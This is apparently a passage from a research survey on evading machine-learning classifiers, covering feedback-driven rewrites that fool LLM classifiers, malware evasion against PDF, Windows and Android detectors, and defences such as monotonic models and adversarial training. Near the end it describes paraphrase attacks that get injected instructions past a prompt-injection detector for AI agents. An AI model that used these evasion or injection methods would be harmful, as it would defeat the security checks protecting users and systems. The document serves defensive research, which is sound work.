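| Change to the review | Changed Jev's answer | Also passed the label check | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary paraphrases | 2.0% | 1.0% | Too few cases |
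| TextFooler | 30.6% | 12.2% | 40% |
| SememePSO (word swaps) | 64.3% | 13.3% | 21% |
| DeepWordBug (character changes) | 22.4% | 18.4% | 82% |
| Charmer (character changes) | 94.9% | 59.2% | 62% |

SememePSO's raw success rate is twice TextFooler's, but almost all of that advantage disappears after the check. Charmer remains effective, but it averaged 5,756 queries per search across four datasets, compared with 329 for TextFooler. The paraphrases didn't use feedback from Jev, so their low success rate shows only that ordinary rewording rarely fools it.

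The label check could be too strict, because Lan and colleagues count a change as a failure if it fools Jev and one of the checking models but no human reader. The check could also be too lenient about meaning, since a rewrite that complains about a different fault would still pass.

Rewriting text with feedback works much better than paraphrasing without it. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, that were used to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier method that asked a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. In their main method, one model explains the classifier's answer and others use that explanation to rewrite the text, for up to eight rounds. This method evaded GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset.

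The highest figure was for hate speech, where Sultana and colleagues noticed that the rewritten texts seemed less aggressive. If a rewrite removes the hatred from a comment, a classifier that no longer labels it hateful is correct. The rewritten spam often left out links and phone numbers, which the researchers say a spammer could put back by hand. But the classifier might then recognise the message as spam, so the attacker would have to test it again.

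An attacker who doesn't mind readers noticing an odd addition can keep the review's wording and append an instruction to it. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports that this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 93.0% to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85.0%.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. They often measure its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa,

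κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 82% of cases and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1.

By this measure, language models do about as well as individual people. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a language model and two people judged 150 examples. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the kappa between the two people was 0.634. *SECA* (2025) found kappas of 0.735 and 0.629 between its language model and two people. Both studies used prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods, so agreement on reviews could differ.

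*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that when a model and a person disagree, the person may have made the mistake, or the text may reasonably support both readings, as "slow but watchable" does. Morris's ten raters also disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of them chose the most popular answer.

A language model can still help spot attacks that have damaged the meaning. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to examine film reviews that five attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly, but the altered reviews scored only 60.6% to 66.2% on a measure meant to show whether the meaning had survived.

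Good average agreement is less reassuring when the judge is part of the search, because the search tends to pick out the judge's mistakes, as in the earlier example of broken programs. Sultana's team saw this with Llama-3-70B, which gave high similarity scores to much shorter texts that contained only fragments of the original. They recommend GPT-4o instead, but a persistent search could find its mistakes too. A safer design would use one judge during the search and have people, or at least a different model, check a sample of the successes afterwards.

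## Malware detectors: the same behaviour in a different file

When malware, which is software written to do harm, is altered to evade a detector, the altered file must still do the same job as the original. This is easier to check than whether a review has kept its meaning, because a computer can run the program and record what it does. The file's appearance hardly matters, since victims open files without reading their bytes.

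### Judging a file without running it

Static detection classifies a file without running it, while dynamic detection runs the program and monitors its behaviour. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues explain in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* that static detection is valuable because it can stop a malicious file before it does anything. But no static method can classify every program correctly, just as no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

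A static detector therefore relies on clues such as the file's size, the readable text inside it and the system functions it lists as imports. Some models read the raw bytes instead of using these handmade features. One is MalConv, a neural network that researchers often use as a test target.

Many of the clues have little to do with behaviour. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from Windows programs. Each file begins with a header for DOS, the operating system that came before Windows, and modern Windows uses only two of the values in it. The parts of a program also have to start at regular intervals, so zeros often fill the gaps between them. Other entries are labels that the program can run without. *Against All Odds* (2020) calls the mismatch between what a detector reads and what a program does the "semantic gap".

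Malware authors can use this slack much as the spammer used harmless words against the toy spam filter. If a detector has learned that legitimate programs contain a lot of readable text, adding such text to a malicious program lowers its score without changing how it runs. The malware author also doesn't have to limit the added text for a reader's sake, as a spammer does, because no one has to read it.

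Demetrio and colleagues changed only parts of a file that don't affect what it does, and found that altering about 2% of its bytes was enough to evade most of the classifiers they tested. All their attacks worked well against MalConv, but only some worked well against a network that tracks where in the file each pattern occurs. An attacker can instead change the file more freely and run every candidate to check that it still works, but this takes much more computing.

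### Evolving PDF files in a sandbox

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, took the second approach with malicious PDFs. They used evolutionary search, described earlier, to alter copies of each malicious file with material from three harmless PDFs.

The property test used a sandbox, an isolated machine that opened each copy in a PDF reader and recorded what happened. The malware in the experiment tried to download more malware, so the test compared the internet addresses that the original and the copy tried to contact. The sandbox only simulated an internet connection.

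The search combined the test and the classifier in a single number. For PDFrate, one of the two classifiers they attacked, it was

fitness(x′) = 0.5 − score(x′) if the sandbox saw the original behaviour, and the lowest possible value if it didn't.

PDFrate gives each file a score from 0 to 1 and flags it above 0.5, so a file had positive fitness only if it both evaded the classifier and passed the test. A file that was harmless because it was broken would fail the test.

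Xu and colleagues narrowed an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs to 500. Of the 9,688 files that seemed to contain code for contacting the internet, they kept the 1,414 that did so when opened in a sandbox. Removing duplicates and files their software couldn't rebuild left 1,384. PDFrate classified 1,378 of these as malicious, but the other classifier, Hidost, caught only 502, so it missed 64% of the set before any attack. The experiment used the 500 files that both classifiers caught.

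| Result | Attack on PDFrate | Attack on Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files with at least one evasive version | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive versions found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per starting file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Starting files whose evasive versions also beat the other classifier | 2 | 388 |

The experiment ran on one desktop computer, which spent most of its time running files in the sandbox. But the attack needed the classifiers' scores and a large number of free queries, which an online service might not allow.

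### What the classifiers had learned

In one example, PDFrate scored the original file 0.998. After the search added pages from harmless documents, the score fell to 0.43. The increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70 lowered the score more than any other single change.

Most malicious PDFs in the training data contained no text, because their authors hadn't bothered to write any, while nearly every legitimate document has some. The classifier had therefore learned to rely on fonts, which have nothing to do with the attack on the victim's computer. Malware authors could add text without affecting the attack. Even a feature that seemed to count embedded scripts actually counted a label that the scripts didn't need.

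Hidost was designed to resist evasion, and in its designers' own test an attack raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That test assumed that attackers could add material but never remove it. Xu and colleagues later found 2,859 evasive files. Some involved deletion, but 761 used only additions, so the assumption can't fully explain the earlier result; the designers also hadn't found the additions that worked.

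The transfer results also depend on the features each detector uses. Hidost's features describe which parts a PDF contains and how they connect. Changing that structure tends to alter the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but changing the counts often doesn't affect Hidost's features.

Xu and colleagues recommend discarding features that an attacker can change without affecting the malicious behaviour. They suspect this would remove every feature of both classifiers. As with the spam filters, high accuracy on ordinary test files did not reveal this weakness.

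### Does a learned attack beat random changes?

Anderson and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious Windows programs with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their agent chose from a list of changes that were supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, and it earned a reward when the detector labelled the modified program benign. The agent received only this label, not the detector's score.

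*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites the project's early figures, in which random changes evaded the detector 13% of the time and changes chosen by the learned policy evaded it 16% of the time. The fuller 2018 experiment used four groups of malware with 200 test files each. The table also shows how many of the 65 antivirus scanners on the website VirusTotal detected a typical file before and after the changes.

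| Malware | Evasion, learned policy | Evasion, random changes | Scanners, learned policy | Scanners, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% | 54 to 26 | 54 to 16 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 52.5 to 16.5 | 44.5 to 9.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 57 to 25 | 56.5 to 20 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 49 to 18 | 49 to 21 |

The learned policy had only a tiny advantage over random changes. A difference of one percentage point is at most two files here, so three of the four comparisons are practically ties. On VirusTotal, fewer scanners detected the randomly changed files than those changed by the policy in three of the four groups. Fleshman and colleagues later ran a similar test on 1,000 files and found that adding a learning agent made no difference.

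The changes also sometimes broke the malware. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked. They attribute the failures to malware that uses unusual features of the file format or deliberately breaks its rules, which a tool can damage when it takes the file apart and rebuilds it. If 80% of evasive files typically still work, the 24% evasion rate for the mixed collection falls to about 19% for working malware. But with a sample of ten, the true share that still work could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

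The rebuilding tool also left traces in the files. Retraining the detector on altered ransomware cut the evasion rate from 12% to 8%, but Anderson and colleagues warn that a retrained model may learn to recognise these traces instead of the malware. Such a model could perform much better in laboratory tests but no better against an attacker who uses different software.

### Android apps with borrowed code

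Pierazzi and colleagues tested their formulation of the full problem, described earlier, on Android malware. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and attacked a detector called DREBIN. Like the toy spam filter, DREBIN adds up weights for features, such as an app's permissions and the web addresses it contains. The attackers knew all the weights.

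Their method copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It chose the pieces that would lower the detector's score most, taking into account their side effects on other features. The copied code never ran, so the app's behaviour stayed the same by construction. To keep the altered apps plausible, the attack took code only from real apps and limited how many permissions an app could gain. The researchers also installed and started each app on a simulated phone. This test shows that the app isn't badly damaged, but it doesn't exercise everything the app can do.

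Every app the method produced evaded the detector, usually after less than 100 seconds of processing. This 100% figure excludes cases where the software that moved the code crashed, which appear as failures in the table. In the cautious version of the attack, the altered app had to score well inside the range of harmless apps, not just cross the threshold.

| Detector | Attack | Success among apps produced | Success counting crashes as failures |
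|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Minimal | 100% | 89.5% |
| DREBIN | Cautious | 100% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | Minimal | 100% | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM | Cautious | 100% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues treat the crashes as bugs in a research tool that a determined attacker could fix. That is reasonable for judging what is possible, but someone using the tool unfixed would have got the lower figures.

Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to alter more features. The attack did alter more features, and still succeeded. Each piece of borrowed code brings many features with it, so counting changed features overstates how much harder the attacker has to work. Sec-SVM also detected less malware before any attack, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while DREBIN caught 5,330.

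### Three years of a malware contest

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, whose phishing and face tracks were discussed earlier, began with malware in 2019. GlobeNewswire's *Endgame, MRG Effitas and VMRay Partner on Machine Learning Static Evasion Contest* (2019) announced that contestants would receive 50 working malware samples and full access to the models. The altered files had to remain fully functional, and a commercial sandbox would run each one to check. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, there were up to three models, which would allow a maximum of 150 points. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports that the company's Jakub Debski scored 133, though the score was provisional because of problems with the testing environment.

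The property test caused more trouble in 2020. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), one of the organisers describes how he introduced a bug while fixing a smaller one. The detectors worked normally throughout the contest, but for the last five days the system accepted every file as working, even if it crashed. A contestant took the lead in the final hours, and the organisers declared him the winner. They discovered the mistake only after he sent in his solution, and then gave first place to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná.

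About 60 people registered that year, and five evaded at least one model with working malware. The others didn't necessarily fail the function check, since some may never have submitted a file.

The sandbox check continued in 2021, as CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021) explains. No contestant got a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the top contestants got between 25 and 32 samples past all six models, and that the best models were evaded less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions.

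Those two results are compatible because one counts samples and the other counts attempts. Suppose a contestant tries 1,000 versions of each of 30 samples, and one version of each gets through. The detector has stopped 99.9% of the attempts, but the contestant has evaded it with every sample. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can test files privately or risks being noticed with each attempt.

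The contests show that working evasions existed. Neither the 2020 account nor the 2021 announcement gives the number of files that failed the function check, so the two sources don't show how often files kept their function.

### PhantomCall

By 2026, some detectors were analysing programs as graphs. A function call graph shows which of a program's functions, or small units of code, call each other. An attacker can change this graph without changing what the program achieves, even though the graph seems closer to behaviour than a count of fonts does.

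*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds functions which run but have no lasting effect. The attacker sees only the detector's label and score. The paper's formal statement of the task matches this report's four-part formulation.

The attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on Windows malware collected in 2025. It was tested against MalConv, which reads bytes, and two graph-based research detectors, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, each at thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%. The results barely changed when the test included only files that the detectors had originally scored as at least 95% likely to be malicious, so the attack's success wasn't limited to borderline cases.

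SAFE+GNN had seemed strong because of the attacks used against it. Those attacks evaded it less than 2% of the time, but they changed bytes or the arrangement of code within functions, and its output depends mainly on the functions as a group. PhantomCall did evade it, but had to add thousands of functions, which an analyst would almost certainly notice.

Of the evasive files tested in a sandbox, 86% to 97% kept their original malicious behaviour. If those files were typical, at least about 73% of attacks (0.85 × 0.86) produced working malware that evaded the detector. The true figure is probably higher, because the lowest success rate (85%) and the lowest preservation rate (86%) may come from different detectors.

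Retraining the detectors on altered files reduced the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%. Simple rules that detect the added structure caught every altered file but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless programs. A company that scanned 10,000 harmless programs would get at least 950 false alarms, which is too many for most uses.

### What a sandbox can miss

A sandbox records what a program does on one machine during one run. Fleshman and colleagues point out that real users' computers are hard to imitate, and that malware can detect when it is being observed and hide its behaviour. Both problems probably contributed to the drop from 9,688 files to 1,414 in the PDF experiment. Xu and colleagues also used only one version of the PDF reader, so an attack on a flaw in another version would do nothing.

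Inactive files make the property test unreliable, as well as reducing the sample size. If the original does nothing in the sandbox, a broken copy that also does nothing matches it, so P(x′) = P(x) holds even though the copy no longer works. Xu and colleagues avoided this by starting only with files that showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox.

A modified copy can match the original's recorded behaviour and still be broken. In the experiment, a copy passed if it tried to contact the right addresses. If the original downloads a program and then runs it, a copy that fails only at the second step would pass this test, though it would be useless to the attacker. Recording more behaviour would catch this fault, but it would also pick up more harmless differences between runs.

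Such differences can make a working file fail the test. Xu and colleagues ran each of their 500 original files ten times and compared several ways of summarising its behaviour. With the best method, a file gave its most common result in 95% of runs on average, but the least consistent files did so in only half. A single run of an unaltered file would differ from the file's usual result about 5% of the time. If PhantomCall's sandbox was similarly noisy, some of the 3% to 14% of files that failed may have worked.

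Inspecting a file's code can't replace running it to check that its behaviour is preserved. Xu and colleagues tried a tool that looks for malicious code in a PDF, and it accepted as malicious many files in which the code was still present but would never have run.

### One model and a whole product

A commercial security product may check a file's reputation, scan it with several models and monitor its behaviour once it runs. An attack that preserves behaviour does not help the file evade a monitor that checks only behaviour, because the file's actions are unchanged.

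Suppose a static model catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and a behaviour monitor stops 80% of the files that run. Without an attack, 100 files run and 20 do damage. If an attack gets 90% of the 900 files the model would have caught past it, 910 files run and 182 do damage. The attack succeeds 90% of the time against the static model, but only about 18% of the 1,000 files get past both defences. That is still about nine times as many as without the attack, so the static model's weakness matters even with a good monitor behind it.

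VirusTotal gives only a rough idea of how real products would respond because, as Anderson and colleagues stress, its scanners don't represent the vendors' full detection systems. CUJO AI, which had similar reservations, uploaded ten original samples from the 2020 contest, and an average of 79% of scanners detected them. The average fell to 62% for the winners' versions, and to 53% for versions the organiser made with a much simpler change that required no search. Some scanners detected an altered file after missing the original.

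Research models can be harder to fool than commercial products. Fleshman and colleagues compared two machine-learning models, one of them MalConv, with four commercial antivirus products, whose licences forbade naming them. Because the products had learned from different and much larger collections of files, the researchers measured how much each system's accuracy fell when they modified the files. The research models coped better with modified malware, though the researchers expect them to adapt more slowly to very new kinds of attack.

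Those products weren't running with all their features either, because the researchers had switched off any cloud features that might upload their private data. Some of the tests also overwrote parts of a file without checking that it still ran. These tests measure how fragile a detector is, but an attacker would still have to find a version of the file that works. The Gmail demonstration described earlier is better evidence about a complete system.

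## Defences that rely on what the attacker cannot change

If a detector's answer depended only on the preserved property, nobody could evade it. Suppose f(x) = g(P(x)) for some rule g. A valid attack needs P(x′) = P(x), so

f(x′) = g(P(x′)) = g(P(x)) = f(x),

and the answer stays the same. A spam filter that blocked a message exactly when a reader would recognise an unwanted offer would catch the mortgage advertisement however many harmless words the spammer added.

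No filter can check directly for P, the property the attacker must preserve, because P is usually a human judgement or the full behaviour of a program. A mail service can't ask a person about every message, and no procedure can determine everything that every program might do. Real detectors instead use features that are quick to compute. Some of these, such as the number of fonts in a PDF, can predict well on ordinary files even though they have nothing to do with the attack. Practical defences try to make the model depend on some part of P, or to limit what the attacker gains by changing everything else.

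### Conserved features

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. A PDF that attacks through a script needs the entry that launches the script, so the attacker can't simply delete that entry. They found 7 conserved features among the 961 in Hidost, 8 among the 6,087 in its predecessor SL2013, and 4 among the 135 in a version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features.

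Ordinary statistics don't find conserved features, the ones an attacker cannot change. Some of them, such as the entry for a document's pages, are common in harmless files too, so they are weak evidence of malice. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. The features that best predict malice often reflect an attacker's laziness, such as a missing author name, and are easy to correct.

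A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted the evolutionary PDF attack described earlier on all 100 test files. But it was a poor detector, missing 11% of malicious files at a threshold where it flagged 4% of harmless ones. At that threshold, a company that receives 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would block 400 of them.

Conserved features can also fail. The PDF format allows more than one spelling of the same internal name, and Tong and colleagues built an attack that respelled the names PDFRate looks for. The malicious function was unchanged, but the feature extractor no longer recognised it, and the classifier built on PDFRate's conserved features missed every file. The attack worked because the feature recorded only one way of writing an instruction that the attacker had to keep.

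### Reducing inputs to a standard form

A defender can counter that attack by converting every name to a single spelling before extracting features. More generally, let c be a function that reduces an input to a standard form. If c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ the attacker can make from x, then f(c(x′)) = f(c(x)), and the attack fails. This is the principle from the start of the section, with c(x) in place of P(x).

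Converting inputs to a standard form works well when the attacker's changes are easy to list and undo. For example, mapping look-alike letters back to ordinary ones almost eliminated the success of look-alike substitutions against the detector of AI-written text mentioned earlier. A cruder standard form replaces counts with yes-or-no answers, so a file with one font is treated the same as a file with seventy. When Tong and colleagues did this to PDFRate, the share of test files on which the evolutionary attack failed rose from 2% to 100%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

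Other standard forms leave in place the changes that let an attacker evade the classifier. Hidost's designers hoped it would be harder to evade than SL2013 because it merges structural paths that mean the same thing. In Tong and colleagues' test, Hidost resisted the attack on 2% of files and SL2013 on 16%. Merging equivalent paths does not help when the attacker can insert and delete whole objects.

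The standard form also has to match how the recipient's software processes the input. The 2022 phishing models partly did this by reading the page structure that a browser builds, but that structure still included elements visitors couldn't see. A perfect standard form is impossible for programs, because comparing two programs' standard forms would show whether the programs are equivalent, which is undecidable.

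Standardising an input can also discard useful evidence. Legitimate senders rarely write "mortgage" with letters from two alphabets, so a filter that corrects the spelling loses a good sign of spam unless it records how many corrections it made.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

Many of the attacks in earlier sections only add things, because removing something might break the program or spoil the offer. A monotonic classifier is one whose malicious score never falls when a feature rises. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed using one against malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. If z is the original file and z′ is the same file with something added, the proof takes two lines:

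φ(z′) ≥ φ(z), because adding content never lowers a feature.
f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)), because f never falls when a feature rises.

A file that scored above the threshold therefore stays above it, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the model.

To make the toy spam filter monotonic, its owner could set every negative weight to zero. The mortgage offer then scores 2.5 however many harmless words it contains. But a colleague's message that mentions a cheap mortgage among the same four everyday words also scores 2.5, where it used to score 0.9 and arrive. No threshold can pass that message and block the two-word advertisement, because both words of the advertisement also appear in the message.

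The proof doesn't cover removal or substitution. The spammer can replace "mortgage" with "home loan", which the filter has never learned, and the score falls to 1.0 with the offer intact. Microsoft describes the same limit for its monotonic malware models, which an attacker can evade only by removing malicious features.

On more than a million program files, Incer and colleagues' classifier detected 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features.

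The first line of the proof fails for many common features. For example, adding text to a file raises its size but can lower the proportion of any particular byte. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested how much this matters on Windows malware. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes such proportions, with 40 features chosen because attackers would struggle to reduce them. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malware files that were still detected under all eight of their attacks.

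| Features | Decision-tree model | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

On EMBER, with the chosen features, the monotonic model was far less accurate than the ordinary model and only slightly more robust. But each attack had only 60 seconds and no access to the model's internals, so a stronger attack might show a larger difference in robustness. The monotonic model's resistance is proven, provided attackers really can't lower the 40 features.

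Gimenez and colleagues also handle some substitutions. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1. Their sum doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can safely use it. A spam filter could likewise count "mortgage" and "home loan" together. Their ERDALT system learns such combinations from examples of attacks by looking for a linear function L with L(δ) ≥ 0 for every observed feature change δ. Because L is linear, no sequence of those changes can lower its value. ERDALT resisted the attacks on 96% of files and had an AUC of 93.0%, but it protects only against changes like those in its examples.

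They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. The proof orders programs by the detector's own output, so it doesn't help designers find those features. But in principle, designers can consider only monotonic detectors without losing anything.

### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

In a detector that adds up evidence, harmless features can cancel malicious ones. MalSets, the detector in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), avoids this by taking the maximum instead. It converts each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. If two features have values of 0.9 and 0.2 in one position, their sum is 1.1 and their maximum is 0.9. Adding a harmless feature with a value of −0.8 lowers the sum to 0.3, but the maximum stays at 0.9.

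Taking the maximum isn't enough on its own, because the attacker can still raise values that the rest of the model treats as signs of a harmless app. MalSets therefore combines the maximum values using only non-negative weights, which makes the whole detector monotonic.

MalSets can also process features that first appeared after training. Most Android detectors check a fixed list of features, but 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year. MalSets passes each feature's name through a general language encoder, which converts even new names into lists of numbers.

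Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that are flagged.

| Design | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
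| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Maximum over features (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

An attacker with full knowledge who could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code evaded each ordinary version of the classifier at least 96% of the time, but never evaded a monotonic version.

The wider vocabulary explains part of MalSets's advantage. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, for 32% of malicious apps, at least one harmless app contained every listed feature of the malicious app, as with the mortgage advertisement. With every feature included, the figure was 3%.

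Whether the monotonic version is worth its remaining drawbacks depends on how many malware authors attack the detector. When every malicious app in the test had been altered, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates, the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker went. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4. By this measure, it is clearly better only when attacks are very common, although an owner who fears one determined attacker may still prefer it. Herzog and colleagues do not cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious code.

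### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes fewer demands on the model's design. The defender attacks their own model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels, and trains again. In symbols, they look for model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

L is the loss, which is high when the model's output is far from the true label y. Δ(x) is the set of changed versions of x that the defender expects. The inner maximum finds the version in that set with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce that loss. For the toy filter, Δ(x) might contain every version of the message with up to four added harmless words.

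The defence depends on Δ(x), the defender's guess at what property must be preserved and what the attacker can do. For images, Δ(x) is usually a distance limit. The best image model from Bartoldson and colleagues, mentioned earlier, still failed on about a fifth of the altered photographs, even after they removed the invalid ones.

For PDFs, Tong and colleagues compared three choices. The first let the simulated attacker change any feature, subject to a penalty. The second did the same but held the conserved features fixed. The third used real files from the evolutionary attack. The table shows the share of 100 test files on which the evolutionary attack then failed.

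| Detector | No defence | Any feature can change | Conserved features fixed | Real attack files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Training on the real files worked better than training with conserved features fixed for SL2013, but slightly worse for Hidost, even though it trained the detectors on the same attack used to test them. Against MalGAN, the generator that only adds features, most of the detectors trained on real files failed every time, while those trained with conserved features fixed never failed. The latter also resisted the respelling attack, with PDFRate doing so on 98% of files. Its training used the conserved features to rule out impossible attacks, but the classifier did not depend on them alone. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed high, with a slight loss at very low false-alarm rates.

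That loss can be much larger. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts to retrain classifiers on attacks drastically increased false alarms.

Training against a broader mixture of attacks can help. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained an Android malware detector together with a second model that detects altered apps. If the detector classifies an app as harmless but the second model flags it as altered, the system returns "not sure". On one dataset, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% under 27 attacks, but not under one that imitated each of ten harmless apps in turn and kept the best result. Its accuracy on unaltered apps fell by less than 2.16%.

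### REPLICANT and the limits of practice

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested adversarial training on Android malware with a stronger attacker. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to choose, at each step, whether to add another piece of harmless code or submit the app to the detector. It loses a point for every addition and every detected submission, and gains a large reward for evading detection. It trains on a surrogate model and then attacks the target, which returns only a label.

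The experiment combined seven detectors, three sets of features and two training periods into 42 models. Each model served as both surrogate and target, giving 1,764 pairings. REPLICANT evaded the target for 78.8% of malware within 20 queries, using 7.4 on average. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which chooses code by its effect on the surrogate's score, succeeded for 65.2%, and choosing at random succeeded for 59.4%. Learning therefore helped far more here than in the earlier Windows experiment, where it barely beat random changes.

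REPLICANT succeeded 96.6% of the time when the surrogate and target had the same design, features and training period, and 73.0% when all three differed. Across all pairings, apps that had already fooled the surrogate evaded the target only 43.3% of the time when submitted without being adapted to the target's outputs. What transferred was mostly a way of choosing the next change, rather than finished evasions.

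These rates assume that the added code never breaks an app. McFadden and colleagues used earlier records to calculate how each addition would affect the features, instead of building and running every altered app. The code comes from work designed to preserve behaviour, but the tool Pierazzi and colleagues used to insert such code sometimes crashed, so a real attacker might do worse.

For the defence, the researchers gave REPLICANT full access to each detector and ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining. They did the same with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, then tested every detector against both attacks. The table shows the average success rate across the seven detectors.

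| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT gave better protection even against the other attack, probably because REPLICANT tries many routes while it learns. One detector, HCC, did worse than average, and Pierazzi and colleagues' attack still evaded it 51.2% of the time. Retraining lowered the average F1 on unaltered apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing, but over three years the retrained detectors did slightly better than the originals.

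McFadden and colleagues then repeated the training with only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% when it was limited to the same half, and rose to 91.3% as it gained the other half. This was a mild test of novelty, since the new pieces came from the same collection and went into apps in the same way, yet nearly all the protection disappeared. The Δ(x) in the training formula had covered only half of what the attacker could do.

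MalSets was tested against code from the same collection, but it doesn't have this weakness because its proof covers any addition, including code that nobody has written yet. This guarantee comes with more mistakes on ordinary apps.

Routine updates can also undo adversarial training. When McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, an attacker's average success rate over the test period rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of attacks to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same F1 as ordinary updates. But this attacker had learned its policy before the updates began and never adapted, so 0.6% is probably too optimistic.

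### Training on paraphrases

For text, Δ(x) should contain every rewording that keeps the meaning, but nobody can list them all. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tried two substitutes for this set. Their detector looks for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, and removes suspicious sentences before an AI agent reads the text. It judges each sentence partly by how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when that sentence is removed.

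During training, they minimised

α × (loss on attacked text) + (1 − α) × (loss on original text),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight the attacks get. In one version, a language model paraphrased the malicious instructions. In the other, the attack shifted the numbers in a sentence's embedding by up to a small limit ε, whether or not any real sentence had that embedding.

The attacks used for testing kept rewording an instruction until it got past the defence. An attack succeeded only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, so a paraphrase that had lost the instruction's meaning counted as a failure. This is a better test of whether meaning was preserved than most text experiments have, but it can't be used for spam or reviews, where a human reader has to understand the result.

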